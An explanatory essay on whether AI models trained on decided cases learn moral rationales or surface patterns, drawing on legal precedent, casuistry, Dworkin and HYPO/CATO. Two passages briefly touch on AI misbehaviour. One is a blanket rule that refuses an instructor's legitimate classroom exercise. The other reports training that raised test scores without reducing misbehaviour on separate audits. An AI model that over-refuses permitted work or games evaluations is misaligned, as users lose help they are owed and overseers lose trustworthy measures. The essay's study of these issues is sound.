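# Training AI values on decided cases: does a model learn to judge, or only to match patterns?

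## What it means to train an AI on decided cases

A decided case is a record of a dispute or dilemma that states the facts, the outcome and usually the reasons. Courts produce the best-known ones, but hospital ethics committees, professional bodies and online forum moderators keep similar records. Training an AI on decided cases means using such records to shape how a language model (a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it) judges situations that nobody has yet ruled on.

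*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why someone might train a model on decided cases. An instructor asks students to attack a simple website that the instructor hosts for the assignment. A model that follows the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would probably refuse to help the instructor. Statutes state general rules, and precedents (decided cases that guide or bind later decisions) show how the rules apply in particular situations. A model trained on enough precedents might therefore treat an attack on the classroom website differently from an attack on a bank, but it might have learned only which words tend to appear in approved requests.

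### The parts of a case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists the five parts that legal writers usually find in a judgment: the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. To illustrate all five with an invented case, suppose that the company behind an AI assistant has a review board whose decisions the assistant must act on.

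- Facts: a woman suspects that her husband is having an affair. He is asleep, his phone lies unlocked beside her, and she asks the assistant to help her find and copy his messages to a colleague.
- Issue: may the assistant help one spouse read the other's private messages without his knowledge?
- Reasons: the messages are private to the husband and to the colleague who wrote back. Marriage does not amount to consent. The wife's suspicion is a reason to talk to him, and it does not outweigh the privacy of two other people.
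- Holding: the assistant should not help a user read another adult's private messages without that adult's consent.
- Outcome: the assistant declines, and offers to help her plan the conversation instead.

The holding is the part of a decision that settles the case and binds later ones. Lawyers also call it the ratio decidendi and distinguish it from the court's other remarks. If the board had added that it might decide differently for the parent of a ten-year-old, that remark would not be binding.

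Judgments rarely spell out their own holdings, so a reader often has to work out how general the holding is. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The manufacturer was liable, but the holding could cover beverages, consumables, articles for human use, or anything that can injure people if its maker is careless. The outcome of the phone case likewise fits a rule about husbands, a rule about adults' private messages, and a rule about personal data of every sort. The reasons given for that outcome narrow the choice, because they rest on consent and the colleague's privacy, and very little in them depends on the couple being married.

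In a later case, the board can follow the phone case, distinguish it or overrule it. Suppose a man asks for help getting into his wife's e-mail on a laptop they share. The device is different and the sexes are reversed, but neither difference affects the board's reasons, so the board follows the phone case and the assistant declines.

Suppose a woman finds her husband unconscious, thinks he has taken pills, and wants to search his messages for the name of the drug while the ambulance is on its way. He has not consented, so the holding as worded covers her request. The board can still distinguish the phone case, which means declining to follow it because the new facts differ in a relevant way. It allows the search and states a narrower holding, with an exception for immediate danger to life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishing a case has two formal limits.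 The new holding must keep the conditions of the old one, and it must still support the old result. An exception for danger to life meets both requirements, but an exception for users who suspect an affair would fail the second, because it would reverse the result in the phone case.

Overruling a precedent ends its binding force on the ground that it was wrong, and only some bodies can do it. England's Court of Appeal could not overrule the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, though it could distinguish the Lords' decisions. Common-law judges who think a precedent is mistaken must still follow or distinguish it until a body with the power to overrule it does so.

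### How cases get into a model

Case law can reach a model in pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), an open collection assembled for pretraining, includes 40 million pages of American decisions and opinions from the Caselaw Access Project, along with 900,000 cases from 479 courts. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that the Caselaw Access Project alone covers 6.7 million cases. Next-word prediction does not single out the holding as the part that matters, so the model learns to predict the text of a dissent, or of a precedent that a higher court later overruled, in the same way.

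Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer decides how much of each case the model gets. Outcome-only training gives it just the facts and the verdict. Jin and colleagues built an extreme version in which every unsafe request came with the same one-line refusal. Another version paired the same requests with a chain of reasoning, written with the help of illustrative cases, before the final answer. For the phone case, outcome-only training would consist of the wife's request and the word "decline". Training with reasons would add the board's points about consent and the colleague.

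Cases can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The simplest score is agreement with the recorded verdict. But this rewards any argument that reaches that verdict, so Jin and colleagues also scored the quality of the reasoning.

The remaining route does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Software finds past cases that resemble the new one and adds their text to the model's input when it decides. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as one use for collections of publicly judged cases.

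All of these differ from alignment to written principles, in which developers give a model general rules or values as text. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are two such texts. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, trains models to reason over written safety rules before they answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares firm rules with cultivated judgment. Rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they don't cover every situation. The constitution mostly favours judgment, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions.

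A model given only a principle such as "respect privacy" must work out how it applies to a particular case, such as one about a sleeping husband's phone, while a model given only the case must work out the principle. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares AI alignment with the theory of how judges should decide cases. It argues that rules and examples need each other, because rules get their content from examples, and examples are useful only once somebody has settled which of their facts matter. Developers already combine the two. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec includes short examples of good and bad responses, often to hard prompts near the line between them. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed the possibility of a body of "case law" around Claude's constitution.

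### What the model might have learned instead

When a model has learned from decided cases, or is given them in its prompt, do its verdicts on new cases depend on the rationale of the old decisions or on surface patterns? The rationale is the set of conditions or reasons that justify an outcome. A surface pattern is a feature that predicts outcomes in the training cases without being a reason for them.

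Suppose the board has decided a thousand requests about messages. Nearly all the requests it refused involved a spouse's phone, and nearly all those it allowed involved the user's own. The rule "spouse's phone, so decline" then fits the record almost as well as "no consent, so decline", and a training procedure that checks only for agreement with the record can barely distinguish between them. OpenAI gives this problem as one reason its models depart from its specification. It says a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes.

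In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the model's intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed, so the examples alone did not determine the values the models learned.

An outside observer has the same trouble telling the possibilities apart. Haas and colleagues, who wrote a roadmap for testing moral competence in language models, named this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A good score on cases much like the training cases does little to show which the model is doing. Transfer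 would be better evidence of reasoning, meaning that the model judges correctly, and for the right reasons, on cases that differ from the training cases in wording, subject or setting.

### Four tests of transfer

A near-miss case differs from another case in one fact that changes the outcome. In the near-miss version of the phone case, the husband has broken his glasses and asks his wife to read him his colleague's messages, and she asks the assistant how to find them. Almost every word of the original request can stay, but the assistant should now help. A model that has learned to decline whenever a wife mentions her husband's messages will get this case wrong. A careful tester would also vary the evidence of consent. The husband might hand her the phone and tell her the code without anyone using the word "permission", or she might say that he surely wouldn't mind, which is not consent.

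Changing irrelevant facts tests for the opposite fault. The assistant should still decline if the request comes on Tuesday instead of Monday, the husband has a different name, the phone is a different make, or the wife writes three paragraphs instead of one. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap with researchers at Google DeepMind, illustrated both kinds of change in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026). Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

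Older models did poorly on this test. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes an experiment with Moral Machine-style dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must spare one group of people or another. Very subtle changes to the labels in the prompt altered conclusions about which lives the models preferred to save. The models included LLaMA 2, from 2023, so the finding supports using the test but is weaker evidence of how a current model would do. Testers need near-miss cases as well as irrelevant changes, because a model that declines everything would pass a test made up only of irrelevant changes.

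The test of a new subject or setting checks whether the model applies the rationale in situations the training cases did not cover. For example, a landlord might ask for help steaming open a tenant's letters. This involves no phone or marriage, but the board's reasons still apply. Or the assistant, tidying the family's computer on its own, might come across the husband's messages and have to decide, without being asked, whether to open them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested a change of setting like the one in the second example. They trained a model on conversations in which it advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, then tested it in scenarios where the model itself faced the dilemma and could act. They also found that training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, which is a good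 reason to distrust scores on cases that resemble the training data. Unfamiliar cases are hard to find, though, because, as May argues, models have in effect memorised the published moral test questions and the commentary on them, so the tester has to write new ones.

A change in the governing rule can change the correct verdict even when the facts stay the same. Suppose the board overrules the phone case and holds that married people consent to each other's reading of their messages unless they have said otherwise. If the wife repeats her request word for word, the assistant should now help her. It should still refuse the landlord, because the new holding doesn't apply to him. A model that has memorized the old verdicts will keep refusing both requests, and a model that treats the new holding as a general loosening of the rules may help with both. A developer who supplies the cases each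 time the model makes a decision can update them by replacing the text. The change is harder to make after fine-tuning, because the old verdicts are already built into the model's weights.

### Predicting a verdict and judging well

Many people would think that new holding is bad. An assistant that applies it correctly has worked out what the board would decide, which is separate from whether the board should decide that way. A model trained on the board's records could learn either what the board would decide or what it should decide, and these can differ even when no rule has changed. Suppose the board tends to refuse people who write in broken English. That fact should inform a model built to predict the board's decisions, but a model built to judge well should ignore it.

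A claim that a model judges well needs a standard, and agreement with past verdicts is only one possible standard. Legal systems differ, for example, on whether parents can recover the cost of raising a healthy child born after a negligent sterilisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both answers may be correct, each within its own body of doctrine. A judge may also be legally right to follow a precedent that is morally mistaken.

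Researchers have used this candidate most. *Position* (2026) separates the "moral value problem", whether a model's outputs reflect people's values, from the "moral norm problem", whether it can identify the right principles and apply them correctly, and finds that research has largely addressed the first. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, likewise report that evaluations have focused mainly on whether models match human judgments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to score more of the reasoning behind a verdict by checking whether a model identifies the morally relevant features, weighs them, gives reasons for them, reaches a coherent judgment, and recognises when it needs more information. The last skill matters in the phone case. If the wife never mentions whether her husband has agreed, the best response may be to ask, but a data set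 that records only "help" or "decline" cannot include that answer.

The two achievements are usually called moral performance, which means producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Commentators disagree about whether present models have moral competence. May does not believe that they do, and argues that talk of their "moral expertise" assumes a capacity that nobody yet has a test for. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* holds that the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites doubters to try one on a dilemma of their own. Such a trial shows how well a model argues, but it provides little evidence about whether the argument produced the verdict, and none about whether decided cases influenced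 it.

Evidence on that narrower point comes from philosophical argument, formal models of precedent, work on real court decisions, comparisons with human judges, and experiments that train models on cases or supply cases when the model decides. Experiments on invented cases have one advantage over the other sources, because the researcher wrote the rule behind the verdicts and can check directly whether the model found it. With real judgments, even experienced lawyers may disagree about what the rule was.

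## Casuistry and the argument that moral judgment is learned from cases

Casuistry is moral reasoning that starts from settled cases and extends them by analogy. Catholic confessors used it for centuries, for example to work out which loans at interest counted as usury. In 1988 Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher, argued for its revival in *The Abuse of Casuistry*. They thought moral understanding lies mainly in recognising plain examples of cruelty, kindness, fairness and lying, and that people are surer of these examples than of any theory about them. Arras illustrates the point in *Principles and Particularity* with the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments. If a moral theory approved of those experiments, most people would give up the theory.

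On this view, decided cases contain most of what a learner needs, and principles are summaries that people write afterwards. An AI developer who accepted this view would put more effort into collecting cases than into drafting a constitution.

### The casuist's method

In *Methods in Bioethics*, Arras (2017) explains the method with a case from a neonatal intensive care unit. Robert Johnson was born at 28 weeks, and his twin died shortly after birth. At ten months Robert weighed 6.6 pounds. He had a severe lung disorder that required a ventilator. He had also suffered a brain haemorrhage, strokes and seizures, and could not absorb enough food. His doctors felt they were torturing him for no good reason, but his parents wanted everything done.

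The casuist begins by describing the case in detail and listing the maxims that people usually apply to such cases. Here two of them conflict. Parents should normally make medical decisions for their children, and doctors need not offer futile treatment.

The casuist then places the case among earlier cases of the same kind, which range from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable conduct. At one end are well-informed, well-meaning parents whose choices everybody respects. At the other is a case the unit itself had handled several years earlier, in which the parents of a baby with trisomy 18, a fatal condition, insisted on surgery to repair an intestine that lay outside the body. They said the operation was God's will. The whole team agreed to refuse, because surgery would have caused a dying child prolonged pain with no benefit to justify it.

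In the last step, the analogy, the team judged that further treatment would be futile and extremely burdensome for Robert too, although his condition differed from the other baby's, so they placed his case near the one in which they had refused. Their decision also made the meaning of "excessive burden" more definite for the next case.

Casuists disagree about what principles add. Hard-core casuists, as Arras calls them, treat a principle as a summary of past verdicts that cannot be used to correct them. Moderate casuists think that a principle learned from cases can then guide judgment and expose mistakes. If the hard-core view were correct, a model that had learned the cases would gain nothing from also reading the principle.

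### Agreeing on cases, disagreeing on principles

Jonsen and Toulmin drew much of their confidence from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which worked on the ethics of medical research in the United States from 1974 to 1978. Jonsen was one of its eleven commissioners, and Toulmin was on its staff. The commissioners held different religious and philosophical views. They started with clear cases of harm, cruelty and fairness, and moved on to harder ones from biomedical research. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes Toulmin's recollection that they usually agreed even on detailed recommendations. When they turned to the principles behind the recommendations, the Catholics cited Catholic ones and the humanists humanist ones, and "they could not agree why they agreed about it".

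Jonsen and Toulmin took part in the Commission's work and favoured casuistry, so they are not ideal witnesses to its success. According to Arras, they say the Commission wrote up its principles at the end, when its members had already agreed on the cases. Beauchamp, who co-wrote the leading textbook of principle-based bioethics, points out in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* that Congress had told the Commission to explore "basic ethical principles", and that the commissioners struggled with principles for four years. In *The Abuse of Casuistry*, a 1990 review of Jonsen and Toulmin's book of the same title, Gaffney found it hard to tell from the book what really went on. He added that Jonsen and Toulmin gave no reason to think the commissioners' shared answers were correct.

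Other committees have had less success. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that debated for two years whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse life-saving blood transfusions, then gave up on specific guidelines. A later presidential commission agreed on access to health care only by replacing a patient's right to care with a weaker obligation on society, and critics thought the recommendation had lost its force as a result.

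The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar case for the way courts reason. In *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993) he broke an analogy into four steps:

1. A decided case has certain features.
2. A new case shares some of those features and differs in other respects.
3. The law treats the decided case in a certain way.
4. Because of the shared features, the law should treat the new case in the same way.

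To take the last step, the judge needs what Sunstein calls a low-level principle, one that explains the old result and covers the new facts without going much further. In the example of the wife and her sleeping husband's phone, the board's holding about another adult's private messages is such a principle, while "Respect autonomy" is too general.

People who reason this way can reach what Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements. They agree on the result and on a narrow reason for it without settling the deeper questions. Arras gives the example of a New York task force on surrogate parenting. Its members could have argued indefinitely over why the practice might be wrong, but could all accept that surrogacy contracts were a form of baby selling.

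A developer could therefore collect verdicts from people who would never agree on a constitution. But their agreement extends only to the cases they have considered. If a Catholic and a humanist reject the same experiment for different reasons, those reasons may well lead them to different verdicts on an experiment they haven't discussed. A data set of agreed verdicts does not record that disagreement. A model trained on it will still extend the verdicts to new cases, in a way that none of the people who supplied them chose.

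### Small steps and selective descriptions

Casuistry owes much of its bad reputation to Blaise Pascal, who ridiculed Jesuit casuists in the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). He accused them of laxity, because with enough ingenuity they could excuse almost anything. He criticised, for example, their reasoning about killing over an insult. A man may kill an attacker to save his life. Some casuists reasoned that a gentleman's honour is worth as much to him as his life, so he may also kill to prevent a slap in the face. A reader might accept each comparison, but the conclusion is far from the original case of self-defence.

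Jonsen and Toulmin reply that Pascal exposed bad casuistry and that the method itself is sound. They therefore need a way to tell good casuistry from bad. One safeguard is to compare each new case with the original clear example as well as with the latest extension of it. A system that judged each case by the most similar past case and stored its verdict as a new precedent could easily lose this safeguard, because after enough steps its nearest precedents would all be its own verdicts.

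Arras describes a related problem with public money. The United States already pays for kidney dialysis, open-heart surgery and other expensive treatments, some of which may cost more than a heart transplant, so one can argue by analogy that it should pay for heart transplants too. Each comparison may be sound, but the total spending could leave too little money for care that would do more good for more people, and a record of individual decisions contains little about this combined effect.

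Someone also has to write each case down and choose what to include. Arras tells the story of one tuberculosis patient twice. In the short version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his hospital room and could infect other people. Readers see a conflict between his liberty and everyone else's safety. In the long version, the room was very cold, the hospital was short of blankets, and he had gone looking for a television and a telephone that the staff had promised him. Nurses took away his clothes. A resident had a guard handcuff his hands and feet to the bed. The doctor in charge of him, who was pregnant and had no effective mask, had never spoken to him. He refused a drug as a painful injection into the muscle but accepted it through a vein. These details raise questions about the hospital's conduct as well as the patient's.

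Arras is also selective about the facts he discusses. He comments that the patient began to cooperate after moving to a better room, but in the long version of the case the man later pulled out his drips and talked about leaving.

A judge usually writes a court judgment's statement of facts already knowing the outcome, and tends to include the facts needed for the reasoning. A model trained on these statements therefore learns from cases where someone has already picked out the relevant facts. A user describing a quarrel with a landlord hasn't done this, and often slants the account in their own favour. So a model could do well on judgments and still lack what Arras calls moral diagnosis, the skill of working out what a case is about.

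### What makes two cases alike

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008), deny that analogy is a distinct way of reasoning. They argue that any two cases have countless similarities and differences. If a judge who calls two cases relevantly alike has a rule for which of these matter, the rule decides the new case and the comparison adds nothing. Otherwise, the judge is reporting an intuition.

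Two of Arras's examples support them. Karen Quinlan was in a persistent vegetative state and on a respirator when the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1976 that her treatment could stop. Nine years later the same court considered Claire Conroy, who had severe dementia and a feeding tube. Quinlan's case gave a good deal of support for removing Conroy's tube if the bleak prognosis and the small benefit of treatment were what mattered, but none if the vegetative state and respirator were. In the other example, doctors proposed taking organs from babies born without most of their brain. Supporters compared these babies with brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already took organs, while opponents compared them with dying fetuses, on whom the National Commission had ruled out life-shortening research. Each comparison depends on a view about what death is and who deserves protection.

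Sunstein concedes much of this. In a passage that Caputo quotes, he wrote that analogy is "dependent on an apparatus that it is unable to produce". He replies that general principles are no safer. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Holmes upheld forced sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare, a very broad principle that he never tested against particular cases that might have restrained him. Sunstein thinks that convictions about particular cases deserve priority, and that low-level principles are justified by cohering with many such convictions. In later work he accepted that some theory is also necessary.

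Alexander and Sherwin's argument counts more against analogy as a justification than as a way of learning. A person can often see that two cases belong together before being able to say why, and a trained model may likewise have learned a rule that nobody has written down. But the cases alone do not determine which rule it learns. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to do the same. The boy has to guess whether he must use the same hand and whether he may put the hat back on inside.

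The phone case illustrates the same difficulty. Suppose the board has decided the first three requests below, and three learners have each inferred a different rule from them. The consent rule allows help if the owner of the messages has agreed or a life is in danger. The benefit rule allows help if the search is for the owner's good. The availability rule allows help if the owner has agreed or nobody can ask them.

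| Request | Consent rule | Benefit rule | Availability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided: a user wants to copy his own messages | Help | Help | Help |
| Decided: a wife suspects her sleeping husband of an affair | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Decided: a wife needs to know which pills her unconscious husband took | Help | Help | Help |
| New: a wife wants to check her husband's flight time so that he doesn't miss the plane; he is at work | Decline | Help | Decline |
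| New: a husband has said his wife may read anything; she wants evidence against him for a divorce | Help | Decline | Help |
| New: a daughter is curious about her late father's messages | Decline | Decline | Help |

All three rules match every decision on record, but any two of them disagree on some new cases. A fourth decision would eliminate at least one rule, but somebody could then write another that matched all four decisions and differed over a fifth. The board's stated reasons favour the consent rule. A learner given only the outcomes will adopt whichever rule is easiest for it to learn, and the developer may not know which one that is.

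### Fit and justification

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, accepted that past decisions usually support more than one reading, and in *Law's Empire* (1986) he proposed a way to choose between readings. He imagined an ideal judge named Hercules deciding a real English case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. A road accident caused by careless driving killed Mrs McLoughlin's daughter and badly injured other members of her family. She was at home, heard the news about two hours later, went to the hospital, and suffered severe shock at what she saw. She sued. Earlier courts had compensated people for shock when they were at the scene of an accident or reached it almost immediately.

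Hercules considers six readings of the law:

- Compensation is due only for physical injury. This contradicts the precedents.
- Compensation is due for shock suffered at the scene but not for shock suffered later. This matches the precedents, but Hercules rejects it because it draws a line without stating any principle of justice.
- Compensation is due when awarding it would make the community richer in the long run. Hercules sets this aside because he is looking for a principle about people's rights.
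- Compensation is due for every injury that carelessness directly causes, however unforeseeable. This sits badly with the rest of the law of negligence.
- Compensation is due for every injury that the careless person could reasonably have foreseen.
- Compensation is due for foreseeable injury, except where the cost to careless people would be ruinous and out of proportion to their fault.

The last two readings both pass Dworkin's test of fit. Hercules chooses between them on justification, by asking which shows the community's legal record in the better light as a matter of political morality. The House of Lords decided the real case in Mrs McLoughlin's favour in 1982.

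The second reading is the main concern in machine learning because it follows the precedents closely, so a training procedure that rewarded only agreement with past verdicts would not rule it out. As Caputo notes, fit in Dworkin's sense is therefore more demanding than statistical fit, because a reading has to connect the cases to some wider moral or political consideration.

Dworkin allows that judges may choose differently. He expected each judge to develop a fairly individual conception of the law, which an observer could describe only through rules of thumb. Arras gives an example of how one record can support very different readings. The political theorist Michael Walzer saw in American public health programmes a commitment to care for everyone according to need. Arras, who shares Walzer's politics, replies that the same programmes could equally be grudging exceptions to a free-market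 system. Fit with the record does not settle the disagreement, and the values that would settle it are also in dispute.

### Particularism and the pattern argument

Dworkin and Sunstein both assume that principles of some kind connect the right verdicts. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that moral judgment does not depend on principles. His main premise is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count against it, or not count at all, in another. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) he imagines borrowing a book and then discovering that the lender had stolen it from a library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. Dancy says that here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's claim. Similarly, pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the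 torture worse.

If Dancy is right, a judge can learn from past cases what a feature might contribute to the next one, but not what it must contribute.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, and then apply them to new acts in ways that other speakers understand. People could not do this unless the acts called right had something in common that a learner could pick up, so the paper concludes that there must be some pattern in the ordinary, non-moral facts. The argument does not require anyone to be able to state the pattern, just as most people can recognise a grammatical sentence in their own language without being able to write out its grammar.

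A feature can count for an act in some cases and against it in others and still follow a pattern. Suppose an act is right when exactly one of two features, X and Y, is present. X then counts for the act when Y is absent and against it when Y is present, and the same holds for Y. Four examples, one for each combination, display the entire rule. A program that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights cannot represent this rule, but a small neural network can, and researchers have trained such networks on moral cases partly because of this dispute. To rule out learning from cases, Dancy needs the stronger claim that the circumstances that change whether a feature counts for or against an act have no limit and no order.

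If the pattern argument is right, a machine can in principle learn from cases, and a flexible enough model trained on enough varied examples should make fewer and fewer errors on new ones, even if nobody can read the rule inside it. On Dancy's view, some errors will persist however many cases the model is trained on, mostly where an unfamiliar circumstance changes the force of a familiar feature. Both views allow for good results on ordinary cases, since Dancy accepts that many features usually count in the same direction. A test therefore has to use unusual cases to tell the views apart, which is another reason to include near-miss cases.

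A particularist can also reply that cruel acts may resemble one another only in being cruel, so a learner who did not already share human concerns would see no resemblance among them. Language models are an awkward test of the dispute because the text they learn from is full of words like "betrayed", "humiliated" and "cruel", with which human writers have already done much of the classifying. A language model's success would therefore not show that the non-moral facts contain a pattern. A system trained on neutral descriptions would provide better evidence.

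### Precedents that were wrong

A learner can also correctly identify the pattern in decisions that were themselves wrong. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that criminalised gay sex, a decision it overruled in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). A model trained in 1990 on the Court's decisions would have learned *Bowers* as settled law. Arras makes the general objection that paradigm cases rest on existing social practices, some of them deeply unjust, so a casuist may only refine a society's prejudices.

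Removing or labeling overruled cases helps only after a court has corrected the mistake. A later decision can also replace an earlier one as the authority without being morally better. Sunstein's examples of fixed points in American law included *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2022, and Americans still disagree about which decision was the mistake.

Defenders of casuistry also argue that people can find grounds for criticising a record of cases within the record itself. In his *Bowers* dissent, Justice Blackmun drew on the Court's earlier decisions about contraception, abortion and the private use of pornography to reach the conclusion that the Court adopted seventeen years later. Martin Luther King Jr. appealed to values that white Christians already professed. Arras adds that people who reason from principles have been just as blind. Philosophers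 endorsed equal respect for centuries while excluding women from it.

These are fair answers to the charge that casuistry is bound to be conservative, but they are less useful to someone assembling training data. Blackmun's opinion was a dissent in 1986, and nothing in the record at the time showed that it was the better argument. Arras points out that Blackmun also relied on a strong principle of individual liberty, and a model would have needed something similar to side with him.

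Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) offers a more exact way to handle mistaken decisions. A judge who concludes that an earlier decision was a mistake can deny it what Dworkin calls gravitational force. The decision keeps its specific legal effect but no longer gives anyone a reason to decide similar cases the same way. Fine-tuning on verdicts doesn't separate these two effects, because each example can also change the model's answers to similar cases. A developer could leave out the mistaken case or include it with an explanation of the mistake. Either way, someone has to identify the mistakes, which can't be done by counting verdicts.

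### Legal theory applied to AI alignment

Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* matches each legal theory with a training method. He compares fit in Dworkin's theory to pretraining and justification to Constitutional AI, a method in which one model judges another's answers against written principles and the second learns from the judgments. He matches Sunstein's theory with proposals for building collections of publicly judged cases.

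Caputo describes these comparisons as stylized, and the one with Dworkin is inexact in an important way. Hercules rejects unprincipled readings while testing for fit, but pretraining includes racist text along with everything else. Caputo considers having a model rewrite such text before another model trains on it, though he suspects that a model trained on examples of evil may be better at identifying good. Pretraining also doesn't produce a shortlist of theories for the later stage to choose from.

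More practically, he proposes higher-order principles for how a model should weigh principles that conflict, for instance by giving majority opinion less weight when basic rights are at stake. Where principles are vague, he would use cases. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, starts from Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but its wording does not settle whether it covers bicycles, an ambulance, or a military truck displayed as a war memorial. Each decision about such a case makes the rule more definite. "Fairness" and "helpfulness" have far more unclear cases than "vehicle" does.

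Caputo would therefore change the public exercises in which people vote on principles for an AI system. When a participant chose a principle, a language model would generate examples of it applied in different situations, and the participant would mark those that matched what they meant. Researchers would then look for cases on which people who had chosen different principles reached the same verdict. Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized", and developers could train models on them.

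Caputo had not tested the procedure, and he identified several problems with it. Someone would have to decide how much weight each verdict carries as a precedent. Some disputes are about higher values, and collecting more cases may not resolve them. A language model also tends to produce typical uses of a word, so it might generate many examples with cars and few with war memorials, even though people need the most guidance on cases like the war memorial.

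## Formal models of precedent and what a stated reason adds to an outcome

Caputo's procedure does not specify how much weight each verdict should carry as a precedent. Researchers in AI and law, who build computer models of legal reasoning, have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s. They wanted programs that could argue from past cases as lawyers do, so they had to define exactly when two cases are alike and when one binds the other. Their definitions make it possible to count how many new cases a decision settles, and how many more it settles once the court gives its reason.

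### HYPO and the door-opener dispute

Everyday similarity is a poor guide to legal similarity. In one line of cases, judges treated a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly like a car, because each could be dangerous without looking dangerous. A program that compared descriptions word by word would probably not group them.

HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built at the University of Massachusetts, compares cases along dimensions, which are legally important respects in which a case can be stronger or weaker for one side. It covered American trade secret law, where a company (the plaintiff) accuses a rival (the defendant) of taking confidential information. It had 13 dimensions and 33 cases. One dimension was the number of outsiders the plaintiff had told about the secret, with a higher number weakening the plaintiff's claim.

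In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) ran the program on facts from a real dispute. Crown Industries developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers and sold it to five shops. It also disclosed information about the pack to a third party, and one of its employees disclosed some to Kawneer, a competitor. Kawneer spent six years developing a similar product, and Crown accused it of taking trade secrets.

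HYPO began by checking which dimensions applied to the dispute, and the number of outsiders did. Another dimension, whether the outsiders had agreed to keep the information confidential, almost applied, since there were outsiders but no agreements. HYPO then retrieved the past cases that shared dimensions with the dispute and arranged them by overlap. One case is more on point than another if it shares all the same dimensions with the dispute as the other does, plus at least one more. Kawneer had two most on-point cases in its favour, *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, and Crown had none. In both cases, the plaintiffs had disclosed their secrets to outsiders and lost.

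The program then wrote an argument in three steps:

1. For Kawneer, it cited *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*.
2. For Crown, it distinguished *Midland-Ross*, because that plaintiff had told 100 outsiders and Crown had told only a handful. It added a counterexample, *Data General*, whose plaintiff had told 6,000 outsiders and still won.
3. For Kawneer, it distinguished *Data General*, because the outsiders in that case had agreed to keep the secret.

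Finally, HYPO changed the facts so that Crown's outsiders had made the same agreement. *Data General* then became the most on-point case, and Crown had the stronger argument. HYPO found this altered dispute, which is close to a near-miss case, by searching for a dimension that almost applied. Anyone writing near-miss cases to test a language model could search the same way.

The real court also relied on *Midland-Ross* when it rejected Crown's claim, but that is agreement in only one case. Ashley and Rissland designed HYPO to produce the best argument it can find for each side, not to give verdicts, because they thought legal disputes seldom have one right answer.

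### CATO and the use of factors

Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven later built CATO at the University of Pittsburgh to teach law students how to argue from cases. CATO replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is a type of fact that is either present or absent and always favours the same side of a dispute. CATO had 26 factors and 148 cases.

Factors make it easy to tell which differences can distinguish a precedent. If Crown cites *Data General*, Kawneer needs a difference that makes Crown's position weaker than the earlier plaintiff's. This can be a factor for the plaintiff in *Data General* that Crown lacks, such as the outsiders' agreement, or a new factor for the defendant. Other differences don't help Kawneer. If Crown had an extra factor in its favour, *Data General* would support Crown's case even more strongly.

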